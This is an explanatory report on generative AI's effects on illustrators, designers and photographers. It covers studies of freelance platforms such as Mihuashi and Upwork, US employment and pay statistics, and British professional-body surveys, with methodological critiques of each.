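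## Commissioned art and design on freelance platforms

Freelance artists negotiate their fees, so cheap generated images can reduce both what they charge and how much work they get. Studies of these platforms in 2022 and 2023 reached very different results. On one Chinese site, the total amount clients offered for anime characters rose by about three quarters after an image generator leaked. Elsewhere, estimates for image work range from no clear change to a 17% fall in job postings. By 2026, illustration's share of postings was falling on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, while graphic design had nearly kept its share.

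### A leaked anime generator

On 3 October 2022, the subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator trained on anime. It cost $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers published the model, which let people run it on their own computers for almost nothing.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses the leak to study Mihuashi, China's leading platform for commissioned art. Clients post a description and a price range, then choose among the artists who respond. Mihuashi keeps 5% of the payment. Zhang and colleagues argue that image generators had little effect on Chinese art markets before the leak, because China had no service of its own and foreign ones were hard to reach or pay for.

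Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 and compared two of the site's 13 categories. They used "tachie", full-length standing pictures of characters, as the affected category because NovelAI's model drew them well, and wallpapers as the unaffected one because they thought wallpapers too elaborate for the model. Their difference-in-differences estimates show how prices, orders and revenue changed for tachie relative to wallpapers.

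"Price" here means the lowest price in the client's range. Across the two categories it averaged 844 yuan (about $120), while the highest averaged about $320. The main estimates also include orders that nobody completed, which were about two thirds of the total. "Revenue" is therefore the minimum that clients offered, not the amount artists received.

### Why the three percentages don't multiply

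Zhang and colleagues report that the average price fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would have reduced revenue by 20% (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80).

The figures are coefficients from regressions on logarithms, which the paper mistakenly treats as percentages. Goldberg and Lam's introduction seems to contain the same mistake, but it matters more here because the changes are so large. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so two of the coefficients sum to the third (−0.643 + 1.21 = 0.567). The last column of the table converts all three to true percentages.

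| | Coefficient | As reported | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The price roughly halved and orders more than tripled, so revenue rose 76% (0.526 × 3.35 = 1.76). The paper thus overstates the fall in price and understates the growth in revenue.

Changes in ordinary averages need not multiply exactly either. Mihuashi's average price times its average number of weekly orders comes to about 104,000 yuan, but its average weekly revenue was 92,000, because prices tended to be lower where there were more orders. The logarithms avoid this problem because each week's revenue is exactly that week's price times its orders, so the average logs of price and orders add up to the average log of revenue.

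If the lower price alone brought in the new orders, the price elasticity was 1.21 ÷ 0.643, or about 1.9. That is much higher than stock photography's elasticity after 2000, which may have been roughly one.

### Who placed and filled the new orders

Mihuashi separates personal orders, where the client may not use the art commercially, from commercial ones. The next table shows the paper's estimates for tachie, converted in the same way.

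| Orders | Average price | Number | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | −63% | about 19 times as many | about 7 times as much |
| Commercial | −9% | +48% | +34% |
| All completed orders | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Completed by artists who registered before the leak | −40% | +222% | +93% |

Much of the fall in the average price came from an increase in cheap personal orders. Commercial clients offered only slightly less than before, so artists who worked mainly for businesses would have seen little change in prices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NovelAI's pictures were not detailed enough for commercial use and carried copyright risks.

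Personal orders jumped nineteenfold, but the estimates imply that there were only about seven a week before the leak, against nearly 80 commercial ones. A change in how Mihuashi sorted or promoted orders could explain such a jump from a low base, and the paper doesn't rule this out. The 48% rise in commercial orders also seems too large for a 9% price cut to explain alone, so something else probably raised demand for tachie or lowered it for wallpapers.

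The leaked model may have affected wallpaper orders too. The paper's example of an order is a background for a "Vtuber", a streamer who appears as an animated character, and some such clients could have used the model to make their own backgrounds. If wallpapers lost orders this way, the comparison overstates the growth in tachie.

The statistical tests don't resolve these doubts. With only two categories, Zhang and colleagues can't measure how much markets normally drift apart by chance. Some of their standard errors are as small as a few quadrillionths, which shows that the calculation failed. The raw trends clearly show the fall in prices and the rise in orders, but attributing both entirely to the leak depends on a single comparison.

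Artists who had registered before October 2022 won 97% of completed orders after the leak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers with generators did not take over the market. But the data end less than five months after the leak, and a new artist needs time to build a reputation. The established artists may also have used the generator, and Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of the pictures these artists sold were generated.

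### Image freelancers on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found losses among image freelancers on Upwork. Using the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers, they compared those offering design, image editing and art with those in other occupations, leaving out writers and others whose work ChatGPT could do. They counted the months after April 2022, when OpenAI released its DALL-E 2 image generator, as affected.

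Based on the comparison, image freelancers started 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than they otherwise would have. Their chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.4 percentage points; the average chance across the whole sample was 24%. The average freelancer in the sample made about $230 a month on the platform, so 5.2% is about $12. The percentages are approximate because most of the monthly observations are zeros, and the formula for handling zeros is sensitive to the units of measurement.

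Hui and colleagues downloaded the profiles in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing from their data. If the people who lost the most work were the most likely to leave, the true losses were larger than estimated.

Image freelancers with higher past income, more demanding past jobs or better success rates lost more work than others. Their hourly rate, number of past jobs and Upwork's Top Rated badge made no significant difference. Among writers, however, those with the badge clearly lost more than others after ChatGPT appeared.

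Image freelancers who had earned more on Upwork lost a larger share of their monthly income. By the paper's coefficients, a freelancer who had earned $1,000 on the platform lost roughly 8%, and one who had earned $10,000 lost roughly 14%. The paper's text overstates this effect by saying that each extra 1% of past income adds 3.3% to the loss. Past income is on a logarithmic scale, so the 3.3% applies when past income is nearly three times as high.

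In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers write that the effects were especially bad for experienced freelancers who offered higher-priced, higher-quality services. For image work, this fits the results on past income and skill, but there is little evidence that higher prices made the losses worse. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have gained more from using generators, or that clients could save more by replacing the best-paid freelancers, who did not cut their prices much.

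### Job postings for graphic design and 3D modelling

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted clients' job postings, which depend less directly on freelancers' decisions to join or leave a platform. They analysed about 1.2 million fixed-price postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. They treated graphic design and 3D modelling as affected from 20 July 2022, when the first of three major image generators became public, and compared them with data entry, audio services and video services.

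Postings for image work fell by 17% relative to the comparison jobs (18% in graphic design and 16% in 3D modelling). The fall was 13% when Demirci and colleagues used only data from before the launch of ChatGPT. Three other statistical methods gave falls of 16%, 12% and 10% for the full period. The method that gave 10% showed almost no effect on 3D modelling.

The 17% depends heavily on how countries and types of job are weighted. Demirci and colleagues used the logarithm of weekly postings in each of 61 countries, so a country with five postings a week counts as much as one with 500. Across the whole platform, their table shows image work rising from 27.6% of postings before the generators to 30.2% after, and the comparison jobs rising from 12.2% to 13.5%. On those totals, image work lost only about 1% relative to the comparison jobs. Both groups gained share as writing and software jobs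 became less common.

The usual way of handling weeks with no postings also understates declines, especially in small categories. Audio services had about one posting per country per week, and many weeks had none. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every count. A fall from two postings to one then looks like a fall of 33% instead of 50%, while a fall from 20 to 10 looks like 48%. If Demirci and colleagues did this, part of the gap between graphic design and audio services comes from the adjustment.

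Data entry, the largest comparison category, declined nearly as much as image work. The averages imply that image postings fell about 9% relative to data entry alone. The 12% figure came from one of the alternative methods, which is designed for counts with many zeros. A decline of around 10% is therefore easier to defend than one of 17%.

Postings also overstate the available work, because as few as a quarter of them led to a hire. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* adds that the fall in postings increased competition among freelancers.

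### A study with no clear effect, and one of short jobs

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect on image work in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, which covers a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They sorted jobs into small markets by the skills required, then compared image-related markets with those where language models were of little use. Postings for image work barely changed between July 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT. After the launch, postings fell by about 5% and the value of transactions fell by about 7%, but either change could have been due to chance.

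Liu and colleagues conclude that image generators may not yet have been powerful or versatile enough to affect many jobs. Their results for transactions are too imprecise to support that conclusion on their own, since the margin of error for the first period runs from a 34% fall to a 13% rise. Their second comparison also treats July to November 2022 as pre-AI, although image generators were already available, which would hide any losses that had begun by then.

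Teutloff and co-authors studied more than three million freelance job postings from about a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* calls this the largest study of its kind. The researchers grouped postings by skill, judged whether ChatGPT could substitute for each skill, and compared demand with its earlier trend rather than with a separate control group. Demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, and short jobs declined most. Demand for novices fell even in work that AI complements, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

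ChatGPT produced only text at the time, so these percentages don't apply to pictures. The result for short jobs may still carry over. A single portrait is like a product description in that the client knows what they want and the job is separate from other work. Designing a brand's whole visual identity requires knowing the client and making many connected decisions. If images follow the same pattern as text, freelancers will lose commissions for single pictures before they lose larger design projects.

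### Why the results differ

The results of the studies of general platforms are more similar than their headlines suggest. The intervals below, calculated from the reported standard errors, show the range of effects compatible with each estimate.

| Study | Months counted as affected | Outcome for image work | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | From May 2022 | Jobs per freelancer | −2% | −3% to −1% |
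| Hui and colleagues | From May 2022 | Earnings per freelancer | −5% | −9% to −1.5% |
| Demirci and colleagues | July to November 2022 | Postings | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2022 to July 2023 | Postings | −17% | −25% to −9% |
| Liu and colleagues | July to November 2022 | Postings | 0% | −8% to +8% |
| Liu and colleagues | From ChatGPT to August 2023 | Postings | −5% | −11% to +1% |

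The two studies' ranges for postings overlap in both periods. Demirci and colleagues' ranges should be wider, because they rest on only five types of job. A fall of 5% to 10% in postings by mid-2023 would be roughly compatible with both studies.

Jobs per freelancer can fall much less than job postings if freelancers leave the platform. If a platform with 100 designers and 100 jobs loses 15 designers and 17 jobs, the remaining 85 designers share 83 jobs, and the average falls by only about 2%. Nobody has shown that so many designers left Upwork, but a small loss among those who stayed does not rule out a much larger fall in the total number of jobs.

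Hui and colleagues also begin counting in spring 2022, but Demirci and colleagues date the public release of the main generators to between July and September. Hui and colleagues' estimate therefore includes early months when few clients could have replaced a designer, which pulls the average effect towards zero.

The choice of control group probably explains much of the remaining difference. Demirci and colleagues' control group included video work, which was growing on the platform, possibly for reasons unrelated to image generators. Comparing graphic design with a growing field makes graphic design look worse. Liu and colleagues chose their control group for its low exposure to language models, which makes sense for studying ChatGPT but not necessarily for studying image generators.

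Tool quality helps explain why Mihuashi changed so quickly. The one thing NovelAI's model did well was what tachie clients wanted, while clients on general platforms wanted logos, packaging and presentations, which early generators handled badly. The direction of the change at Mihuashi may have another cause. The artists' own work became cheaper there, which attracts clients. On the general platforms, the main change may have been that a rival product became cheaper, which draws clients away from artists.

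### Upwork in 2025 and 2026

All of these studies end within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, so they cover only early tools. Today's generators are far more useful for everyday design.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) has newer data. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, sorted Upwork's job postings by type and applied the same categories to more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026. The relative changes in the table are calculated from their figures.

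| Type of work | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2026 | Change in a year, percentage points | Relative change | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% | 2.30% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% | 5.91% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% | 0.15% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.34% | +0.04 | +3% | 0.14% |
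| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% | 1.02% |
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% | 14.45% |

Graphic design and illustration each lost 0.14 points of share, but illustration is a much smaller category, so it lost a ninth of its share in a year. Illustration also makes up a far larger share of ChatGPT use than of Upwork postings, as we would expect if people were making pictures for themselves that they might once have commissioned. But many of those conversations are personal, and someone who makes a picture of a friend's dog for fun would probably never have hired an illustrator.

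Chin and colleagues studied 63 types of work and found that those more common on ChatGPT than on Upwork tended to lose share on Upwork between 2023 and 2025. The pattern held for 43 of the 63. Web and mobile design was an exception. It lost share even though hardly anyone used ChatGPT for it, possibly because clients turned to other AI tools that build whole websites.

These figures are shares, and the number of postings may have moved differently. Chin and colleagues don't give totals, but they write that content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between 2023 and 2025, so the total must have fallen too. Graphic design could have kept its share in those years and still lost a good deal of work. It is unclear whether the total kept falling into 2026.

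Some of the strongest growth was in work that uses AI. Chin and colleagues class a posting as AI-related if it asks for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Video production's share of these postings grew between 2023 and 2025, and some clients wanted AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics. Freelancers who could do all three may have gained clients while portrait illustrators were losing them.

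AI-related projects of all kinds had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other projects of the same type in the same month. Freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher, so most of the extra money paid for extra work. Chin and colleagues cite earlier Upwork research that found small, self-contained AI tasks were becoming more common but less lucrative.

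OpenAI sells a product that competes with freelancers, and Upwork earns money when clients hire them, so both companies have reason to prefer the conclusion that AI changes freelance work without destroying it. The shares come from simple counts and are probably reliable. The lack of totals is a more serious limitation, because they would show whether designers as a group had less work.

A Bangladeshi designer interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) said that AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days, which gives clients a reason to offer less. Chin and colleagues do not report how rates for ordinary design work have changed.

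### Whether new orders made up for lower prices

Mihuashi is the only platform here where lower prices came with higher total revenue. Revenue from completed orders roughly doubled, so the average artist's income rose only if the number of active artists less than doubled. Zhang and colleagues don't report that number.

The paper also doesn't report how many hours artists worked. Completed orders more than tripled while the average price fell by 39%. If each commission took as long as before, artists earned 39% less per hour and had to draw three times as many pictures to double their income. They would have kept their hourly pay only if the time per commission also fell by 39%. That is possible, since a generator can supply a first draft and the new personal orders may have been simpler. But the claim that artists benefited depends on commissions taking less time, and the paper has no evidence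 on whether they did.

The new demand was also vulnerable because it came mostly from individuals who wanted something cheap, and they have the least reason to keep paying an artist once they can make something good enough themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that clients still needed artists because the generators of the time could not make small changes on request. Newer generators can make such changes, so that protection has weakened since 2023.

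There is no sign that new orders on the general platforms made up for lost ones. Image freelancers on Upwork had fewer jobs and lower earnings, and the best available estimates of job postings elsewhere are flat or falling. The losses measured up to 2023 were modest on average. A 14% loss would have been hard on someone who had earned $10,000 from past jobs and depended on the platform, though many freelancers used Upwork only occasionally.

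### Work that left the platforms

A designer who gets fewer jobs on Upwork may be getting more elsewhere. Hui and colleagues can't observe work outside the platform, but they cite 2017 research by Horton that found few freelancers using several platforms at once and little switching between online and offline hiring. That research predates image generators and doesn't cover clients who find a good designer through a posting and then hire them directly for years.

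Research by Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, as described by Chin and colleagues, found that freelancers in fields more exposed to AI moved away from their usual work and bid on higher-value contracts, although specialised skills made it harder to move. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, cite the same research as evidence that freelancers applied for a wider range of jobs in search of new niches. An illustrator who switched to bidding on video work would no longer be counted in the illustration figures, despite still being on the platform.

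Some clients commission work in online art communities. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes these clients as paying both for an image and for assurance that it reflects the artist's own skill. A generated picture is a poor substitute for them, however cheap it is. Artists who already have a following in these communities may be better placed than those on general platforms, but they now have to convince clients that they drew the work themselves. None of the platform studies measures how much clients spend in these communities.

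## Artists in national employment and earnings data

Some freelancers lost work on platforms, but US national data show no general fall in artists' pay up to 2024. Staff jobs for graphic designers fell by nearly 8% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to the main official survey. That survey misses most photographers and musicians, because they work for themselves.

### Makridis's comparison of artistic occupations

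In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, Makridis compared US artistic occupations with high and low exposure to language models. An occupation's exposure score is roughly the share of its tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, and about 0.50 for art directors. Actors score 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

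Makridis estimated, for each year from 2017 to 2024, whether pay, employment and hours changed more in occupations with higher exposure scores. This is a difference-in-differences comparison that uses degrees of exposure instead of two groups. If the estimate for pay in 2023 were −0.10, for example, the pay of composers (who score 0.70) would have fallen by about 6.6% relative to that of dancers (who score 0.04), since 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.04) = 0.066.

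The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about their staff, and the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which surveys households, including those of freelancers. In the employer data, pay followed a similar path in more and less exposed occupations, with estimated differences that were slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the household data, artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but some of that gain faded by 2024.

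The employment results are less clear. Some estimates show weaker growth in exposed occupations in 2023, but the pattern depends on how Makridis set up the comparison. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis notes that employers can change hiring and contracts before they change wages, so early harm would probably appear in employment first.

Artists' hours rose more clearly than their pay. The increase in hours began in 2022 and lasted through 2024. Makridis suggests that artists may have been doing more revisions and experiments without earning more for them. If so, their hourly earnings fell even though their yearly earnings did not. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so something else must have started the increase.

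*Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) uses two surveys to guard against the quirks of either one, and the household data let Makridis adjust for workers' personal characteristics. It also uses a Gallup panel that questioned workers repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. About a quarter of artists used AI frequently, compared with a fifth of all workers, mostly for ideas, drafts and small tasks. Frequent users reported both more job satisfaction and more burnout, but much of this difference disappeared once Makridis accounted for stable differences between people. AI users also earned slightly more, though the margins of error were wide. Makridis calls the findings "somewhat positive".

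### Why the comparison could miss a loss

The exposure scores are based on what language models can do, so they are a poor measure of exposure to image generators. An illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator even if a language model could help with few of their tasks. If such artists count as lightly exposed, their losses make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison. The official statistics also put illustrators in the same category as painters and sculptors.

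Performers are an awkward comparison group. Hollywood actors spent months on strike in 2023, which would have made exposed occupations look better by comparison, but live performance was still recovering from the pandemic, which would have made them look worse. Animators and directors also lost work during the strikes, so the overall bias could go either way. Makridis compared artists with one another, so a loss that affected all artists equally would not show up.

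The employer data also reflect changes slowly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), each edition combines six rounds of responses collected over three years, so only one of the six rounds in the May 2023 edition and three of the six in the May 2024 edition came after ChatGPT's release. The Bureau updates wages and each workplace's total employment, but it estimates the mix of occupations partly from older answers. If a publisher replaced half its designers with other staff in early 2023, the change might not appear until the publisher next answered the survey.

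### US figures since 2022

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey counted 212,720 graphic designers, probably in its May 2023 edition, with a relative standard error of 0.7%. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles official data, gives counts of 214,260 for May 2024 and 197,830 for May 2025, a fall of 7.7% in a year. If the later estimates are about as precise as the first, the drop is much too large to be sampling error.

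Two consecutive editions share four of their six rounds, so the change in the newest responses may have been larger than the published change. If all six rounds counted equally and nothing else changed, the two new rounds would need to include about 23% fewer designers than the two they replaced, which were three years older, to produce the published change. The Bureau's method is more complicated, so this only illustrates how much pooling can obscure.

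Median pay for graphic designers rose 2.7% in the same year, roughly in line with prices. The median also rises when the lowest-paid designers lose their jobs, so those who kept theirs may not have gotten a raise.

A broader official count that includes self-employed designers fell only 1.8%, from 270,900 in 2022, as listed in O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*, to 265,900 in 2024. The Bureau projects a rise to 271,500 by 2034.

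The employer survey counted 51,760 staff photographer jobs in May 2025, 9% more than in 2022 and slightly more than before the pandemic. Median pay rose 11%, to $21.47 an hour, while consumer prices rose about 10%. Some of the job growth probably came from pandemic-era responses dropping out of the three-year sample.

Median pay for fine artists, including illustrators, fell 8.4% in a year, from $60,560 to $55,490. This is the sharpest fall in these figures, but the survey counts only 11,220 fine artists, and Adobe warns against drawing strong conclusions from one year's change.

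The table compares the employer survey with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, which comes from a household survey. The number of people working is the labour force minus the unemployed.

| Occupation | Staff jobs, May 2025 | People working, 2025 | Staff jobs as a share of people working | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
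| Graphic designers | 197,830 | 285,000 | 69% | 4.8% |
| Artists, animators and art directors | 95,780 | 302,000 | 32% | 4.6% |
| Photographers | 51,760 | 215,000 | 24% | 2.6% |
| Musicians and singers | 36,180 | 166,000 | 22% | 4.6% |

The shares are rough because one survey counts jobs and the other counts people by their main job. Still, they show that data on staff jobs represent graphic designers reasonably well but photographers and musicians poorly. The unemployment rates are close to the 4.3% rate for all US workers, except for photographers, whose rate is lower. A government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that the survey's 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with those of earlier years.

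### Creative industries and younger workers

US employment in film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting fell after late 2022 while average employment in other industries rose, according to Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*. The study uses payroll records, which include accountants and other staff who don't make creative work but leave out freelancers. It also excludes design firms and performing arts companies. Publishing here includes software, so job cuts at technology companies could account for some of the fall.

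Palmedo and colleagues then examined whether employment rose along with the number of job advertisements that listed AI skills. The relationship was negative or statistically insignificant among the youngest and oldest workers, women, and people without a four-year degree. It was positive among graduates, men, and mid-career workers, though it weakened after generative AI spread. The study doesn't establish that AI caused any of these patterns, but they raise the possibility that stable employment totals hide losses among people starting out.

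In the wider workforce too, US companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, according to the 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. A studio that stops hiring junior designers may keep all its existing staff, so total employment falls only gradually as people leave.

Evidence from other countries is mixed and mostly less specific to artists. The same review reports that employers in China advertised less often for design and other skills that AI can easily replace. In Denmark, effects on workers were smaller than 1%, but that result is not specific to artists.

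*The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026) estimated that 36% of Canada's creative-sector workers, who number about 690,000, had jobs that AI was likely to affect and more likely to replace in part than to assist, compared with 29% of all Canadian workers. The employment numbers come from the 2021 census, before the current generators, so the estimate shows who might be at risk but doesn't measure job losses.

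### Losses that surveys can miss

The household survey counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so a freelance illustrator whose paid work drops from 40 hours a week to 15 still counts. The employer survey does not cover freelancers. The American Community Survey is the best of the three sources for detecting such a loss because it records hours and self-employment income. But people report their income for the previous 12 months, so the 2024 answers partly describe 2023.

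Second jobs cause a similar problem. Someone who earns most of their living in a café and the rest from portrait commissions usually counts as a café worker, so the recorded number of artists doesn't change if the commissions stop. A full-time illustrator who gives up and takes a café job leaves the occupation without adding to its unemployment rate.

A study of earnings can also leave out royalties, because the American Community Survey groups them with interest, dividends and rent, separately from wages and self-employment income. Royalties are the income that stock photographers and songwriters are most likely to lose to generated content.

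Even a survey that covers the right people can include too few of them to show modest changes. About one in 770 members of the US labour force is a photographer, so a survey of 50,000 workers would include about 65. By chance, that number could easily range from 50 to 80, so nobody could detect a 10% fall from one such survey to the next. Pooling several months of data helps, but only to a limited extent, because the official household survey interviews many of the same people repeatedly.

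Headcounts also don't measure how hard it is to find a new job. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that US workers highly exposed to AI had larger declines than other workers in their chances of finding a job or switching to a new one. Employment figures count a designer who stays in a bad job because no one else is hiring the same as one who is happy there. This may help explain why official figures look less worrying than the survey of 378 professional visual artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), where respondents reported fewer job opportunities.

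### Why platforms may overstate the loss

Freelance platforms specialise in short, self-contained jobs, which generators can most easily replace. Vu and Laghaei argue that people accept imperfect AI output when mistakes matter little and the savings are large, which puts freelance and entry-level work most at risk. Besides making images, a staff designer attends meetings, checks files for the printer and keeps a brand consistent for years, so an employer who automates image-making still needs someone to do the other work.

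Chiu and colleagues also report that lower demand led some workers to leave a platform, and those who found staff jobs or direct clients may have lost little income overall.

Data from freelance platforms can show a clear decline while national surveys show little change, and both can be correct. Suppose a tenth of all graphic design work goes through platforms, and that work shrinks by 15% while the rest stays the same. Total work falls by only 1.5%, which would be hard to detect in a national survey, although freelancers who depend on platforms would notice the decline.

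### Interest rates, film and games

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, while image generators and ChatGPT were spreading. Higher rates lead companies to cut advertising and make it harder for start-ups and games studios to raise money, so designers can lose work even if their employers never use AI. Unemployment in occupations exposed to language models began to rise relative to other occupations in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

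Film and games also lost work for reasons other than AI. Studios stopped many productions during the 2023 strikes, and games companies that had expanded in the pandemic laid off thousands of people in 2023 and 2024. Unemployment in 2025 was 9.3% among film and television camera operators and editors, and 26.8% among actors, who often have gaps between jobs. Actors have a low exposure score, so their rate is more likely to reflect conditions in film and television than competition from language models. Photographers' much lower rate is weak evidence that image generators haven't reduced their work, because many are self-employed and can lose clients without becoming unemployed.

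Pay also started falling too early for generators to be the only cause. After inflation, graphic designers' median pay began to fall after 2020 and fine artists' peaked around 2021, according to Adobe. Special effects artists and animators, who have a fairly high exposure score, still earned 17% more in 2025 than in 2015 after inflation.

The recent fall in graphic designers' staff jobs is harder to attribute. The May 2025 edition replaced responses from late 2021 and early 2022 with ones from late 2024 and early 2025. Between those dates, interest rates rose, technology companies cut staff, and generators became useful for everyday design. Comparing designers with their colleagues would help separate these causes. If advertising agencies cut all their staff at the same rate, smaller budgets would be the likelier explanation. A fall in designers' share of agency staff would point more towards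 generators.

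## How working conditions have changed for illustrators, photographers and designers

Artists who have kept their jobs and clients often do different work than they did in 2022. Clients send them generated pictures as briefs, ask them to redraw these pictures, and mention generators when offering lower fees. In surveys by British professional bodies, between 26% and 58% of illustrators and photographers say they have lost work to generative AI. These surveys are useful evidence of what has changed, but they probably overstate how many people are affected.

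### Generated briefs, lower fees and shorter deadlines

The Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, received 549 replies to a survey in 2026. According to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, 62% of respondents had found generated images in a client's brief or moodboard (pictures showing the look the client wants). Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw a generated image. Fewer reported pressure to accept lower fees (31%) or shorter deadlines (27%).

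A generated draft can save time by showing an illustrator what the client likes, but by then the client has settled much of the composition and style. A Bangladeshi designer interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* said that many clients now generate an idea and send it as the brief, and that designers then have to redo it "in our own way".

In a survey by Jiang and colleagues of artists mostly in North America and Europe, 65% said their deadlines had not changed and 33% said they had become shorter. Since 85% of respondents never used generative AI in their work, at least half of those with shorter deadlines had to meet them without it.

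*One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026) reports that about 12% of creatives in a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, including manga artists and illustrators, had lost income because of generative AI. Some of their clients wanted faster work for lower fees and required them to use AI tools. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said AI had reduced their income. Differences in country and occupation may explain some of that gap, but differences in who chose to answer probably explain much of it.

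### Surveys of lost work

The figures for photographers below come from PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The Society of Authors, whose members include writers and illustrators, invited its 12,500 members and other authors to answer its survey, according to Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*.

| Survey | Replies | Recruitment | Reported effect of AI |
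|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Photographers, January 2026 | about 600 | its roughly 3,000 members | 58% had lost commissioned work |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 | open link that people passed on | 46% had lost work |
| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 | social media, personal contacts, a convention | 54% had a lower income |
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 787, including writers and translators | members and other authors | 26% of illustrators had lost work |

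In the Association of Illustrators' survey *AI and the Future of Illustration*, 46% of respondents reported losing work. The share among all illustrators may be lower, because people who have lost work have more reason to spend ten minutes on a survey about AI. The invitation asked for replies from people whom AI had not affected, but it also mentioned reduced fees and shorter deadlines before the first question and said the answers would support campaigning. If 30% of illustrators had lost work and they were twice as likely to reply as the others, 46% of the replies would report a loss.

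Respondents also have to judge why they lost a job, often knowing only that a client stopped hiring them. In its report, the Association warns against blaming AI alone, because a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets have also hurt illustrators. More than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and 22% had lost over half of that income, but these figures include losses from every cause. Self-reports can also omit losses, because a client who generates a picture doesn't have to tell the illustrator who would otherwise have drawn it.

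Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over 12 months, about 40% at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. Of the illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% reported lost work, compared with 36% of the others. 新京报 gives no reason for the difference.

The share of British illustrators who reported losing work to AI rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in a later survey. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, calls this a 14% increase, but it was 14 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms. The question seems to have been whether illustrators had ever lost work to AI. Among the same people, that share can only rise, even if fewer jobs disappear than in the year before. Anyone with the link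 could respond, so the two surveys probably also reached different people.

The photographers' survey at least has a known response rate, of about 20%. The share of all members who had lost work could be anywhere from 12%, if none of those who didn't respond had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. Among respondents, the share was 58%, the same as in 2025, so this survey doesn't show the problem spreading to more photographers.

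The Association of Photographers' financial figures are much weaker. Its press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), says members' income is "down by 142%", which is impossible. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* shows that 142% is the increase in the average reported loss, from £14,400 to £34,900. Respondents' overall income had risen by 10%.

PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", and the dollar amount suggests that the correct figure is £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives only 29 people, so a few large losses could have produced most of the increase. PhotoWorkout estimates the loss for the whole membership at £104.7 million, which is £34,900 multiplied by 3,000. That assumes every member lost the same amount, although the members include students and agencies and many respondents had lost nothing.

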